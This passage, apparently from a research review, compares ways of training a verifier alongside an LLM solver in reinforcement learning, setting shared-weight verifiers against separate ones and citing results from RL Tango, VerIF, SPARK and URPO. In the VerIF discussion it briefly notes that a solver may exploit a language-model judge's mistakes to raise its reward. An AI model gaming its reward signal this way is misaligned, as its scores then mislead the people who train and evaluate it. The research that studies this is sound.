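A separate verifier can also learn alongside the solver. In *RL Tango* (2025), Zha and colleagues started the solver from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the verifier from Qwen2.5-7B, then alternated three solver training steps with one verifier step. The verifier judges each step of a solution and then the whole solution, but receives its correctness reward only if the overall verdict matches the outcome label. The solver is rewarded for a correct final answer and for steps the verifier accepts, with the weight on the step reward shrinking during training.

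Most early solutions were wrong, so Zha and colleagues gave more weight to verdicts on the rarer class to keep the verifier from rejecting everything.

After 200 solver steps, average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for ordinary GRPO. The solver matched the final MATH-500 accuracy of ordinary GRPO after 60 steps. The reduction in computation was smaller than this suggests, because the verifier also needed about 20 steps in that time, plus 40 before the solver began, and had to write an assessment of every solution.

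A smaller experiment shows why the verifier has to keep learning. The task was to join the last letters of several words, and the solver and verifier each had 1.5 billion parameters. When the verifier was frozen, the solver ended up performing worse than one trained with ordinary GRPO, because the verifier's inaccurate judgments of its steps misled it early on. The verifier soon stopped improving when the solver was frozen instead.

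Zha and colleagues didn't train a version with shared weights, so the gains could come from the extra feedback and computation. Their two networks also belong to the same family and may share gaps from pretraining.

### Evidence from outside the model

Reference solutions and code add information that neither network has. Wu and Raghunathan's verifier, for example, used reference solutions during training but not afterwards. Such training can fill a gap in the weights if the training problems expose it.

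Running code gives evidence only about what the code tests. A program that adds 9, 8, 5 and the stray 3 from Tina's problem will return 25 every time. *VerIF* (2025) combined code with a language model to check whether responses followed instructions. Code alone performed poorly as a reward because it covered only some of the requirements. With the language model alone, reward rose faster, possibly because the solver could exploit the language model's mistakes more easily.

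### The case for sharing weights

A shared verifier can train on the solver's current errors, as in RISE, without collecting solutions separately. *SPARK* (2025) reuses the solver's answers to train one model to solve, judge and reflect, and describes better judging and better solving as reinforcing each other. But training on current errors doesn't require shared weights. *RL Tango* does it with two networks, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports better results when a separate reward model trains on responses from the current solver.

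A shared network also gives the verifier direct access to the solver's internal signals. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) freezes the solver's weights and adds a small set of trainable adjustments and a scoring layer, together about 1% of the solver's size. The verifier runs the adjusted network on a piece of text and turns its final-layer states into a score. If the score is too low, the solver writes four alternatives and the method keeps the highest-scoring one.

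This also preserves most of the practical advantage of serving only one model. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter solver takes 14 gigabytes of memory. A separate verifier of the same size would take another 14 gigabytes, while adding 1% more parameters to the solver takes about 0.14.

Training all the shared parameters on both tasks has its own risks. Batjargal (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, applied SPARK's approach to a 3-billion-parameter coding model. The model improved on the training problems but not on new ones. It also drifted about 34 times as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as a model at the same stage of training that was trained only on test results. The comparison model wasn't trained to judge solutions, so the extra task could have caused the drift even with separate weights.

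### Shared and separate verifiers compared

Sareen and colleagues made the closest comparison. Their shared verifier was about as accurate as a separate one trained on solutions from the same RL^V run. But the shared verifier learned from those solutions as the solver was changing, while the separate one learned from a record of them.

The two verifiers may also make different mistakes despite their similar accuracy. One might miss errors that the solver makes repeatedly, while the other misses rare ones. The first would be much less useful for choosing among that solver's answers, because the errors it misses would recur across samples.

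In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to answer questions and rank its own answers. They compared it with a solver guided by a separate, frozen judge. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, the shared model averaged 35.7% on mathematics and the solver with the separate judge averaged 32.7%. Starting from Qwen3-8B, the two scored almost the same, at 39.6% and 39.8%.

The shared Qwen2.5 model also judged better, scoring 85.2 on a test of preference judgments against the separate judge's 83.6. But the shared model's score comes from a training run that had no open-ended instructions and in which the model never ranked its own answers for reward. The separate judge trained only on preference data, while the shared model also trained on mathematics and code.

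The comparison in Soft-SVeRL favors separate verifiers, but Dash and colleagues used larger models for that role and trained the solver for longer.

| Comparison | Result | What differed besides weight sharing |
|---|---|---|
| RL^V | about equal verifying accuracy | when the verifiers trained, and possibly total computation |
| URPO | shared model ahead on Qwen2.5, about equal in mathematics on Qwen3 | the judge's training data, and whether it kept learning |
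| Soft-SVeRL | separate verifiers ahead | the verifier's size and the length of training |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of sharing weights. A cleaner test would compare a verifier that shares the solver's weights with a separate one, starting all of them from the same model and giving both verifiers the same solutions, labels and amount of computation. It would measure how often each verifier accepts the errors that the solver makes repeatedly. Adding a verifier from another model family, with similar accuracy and the same training, would show how much of the overlap in errors comes from the common starting model.
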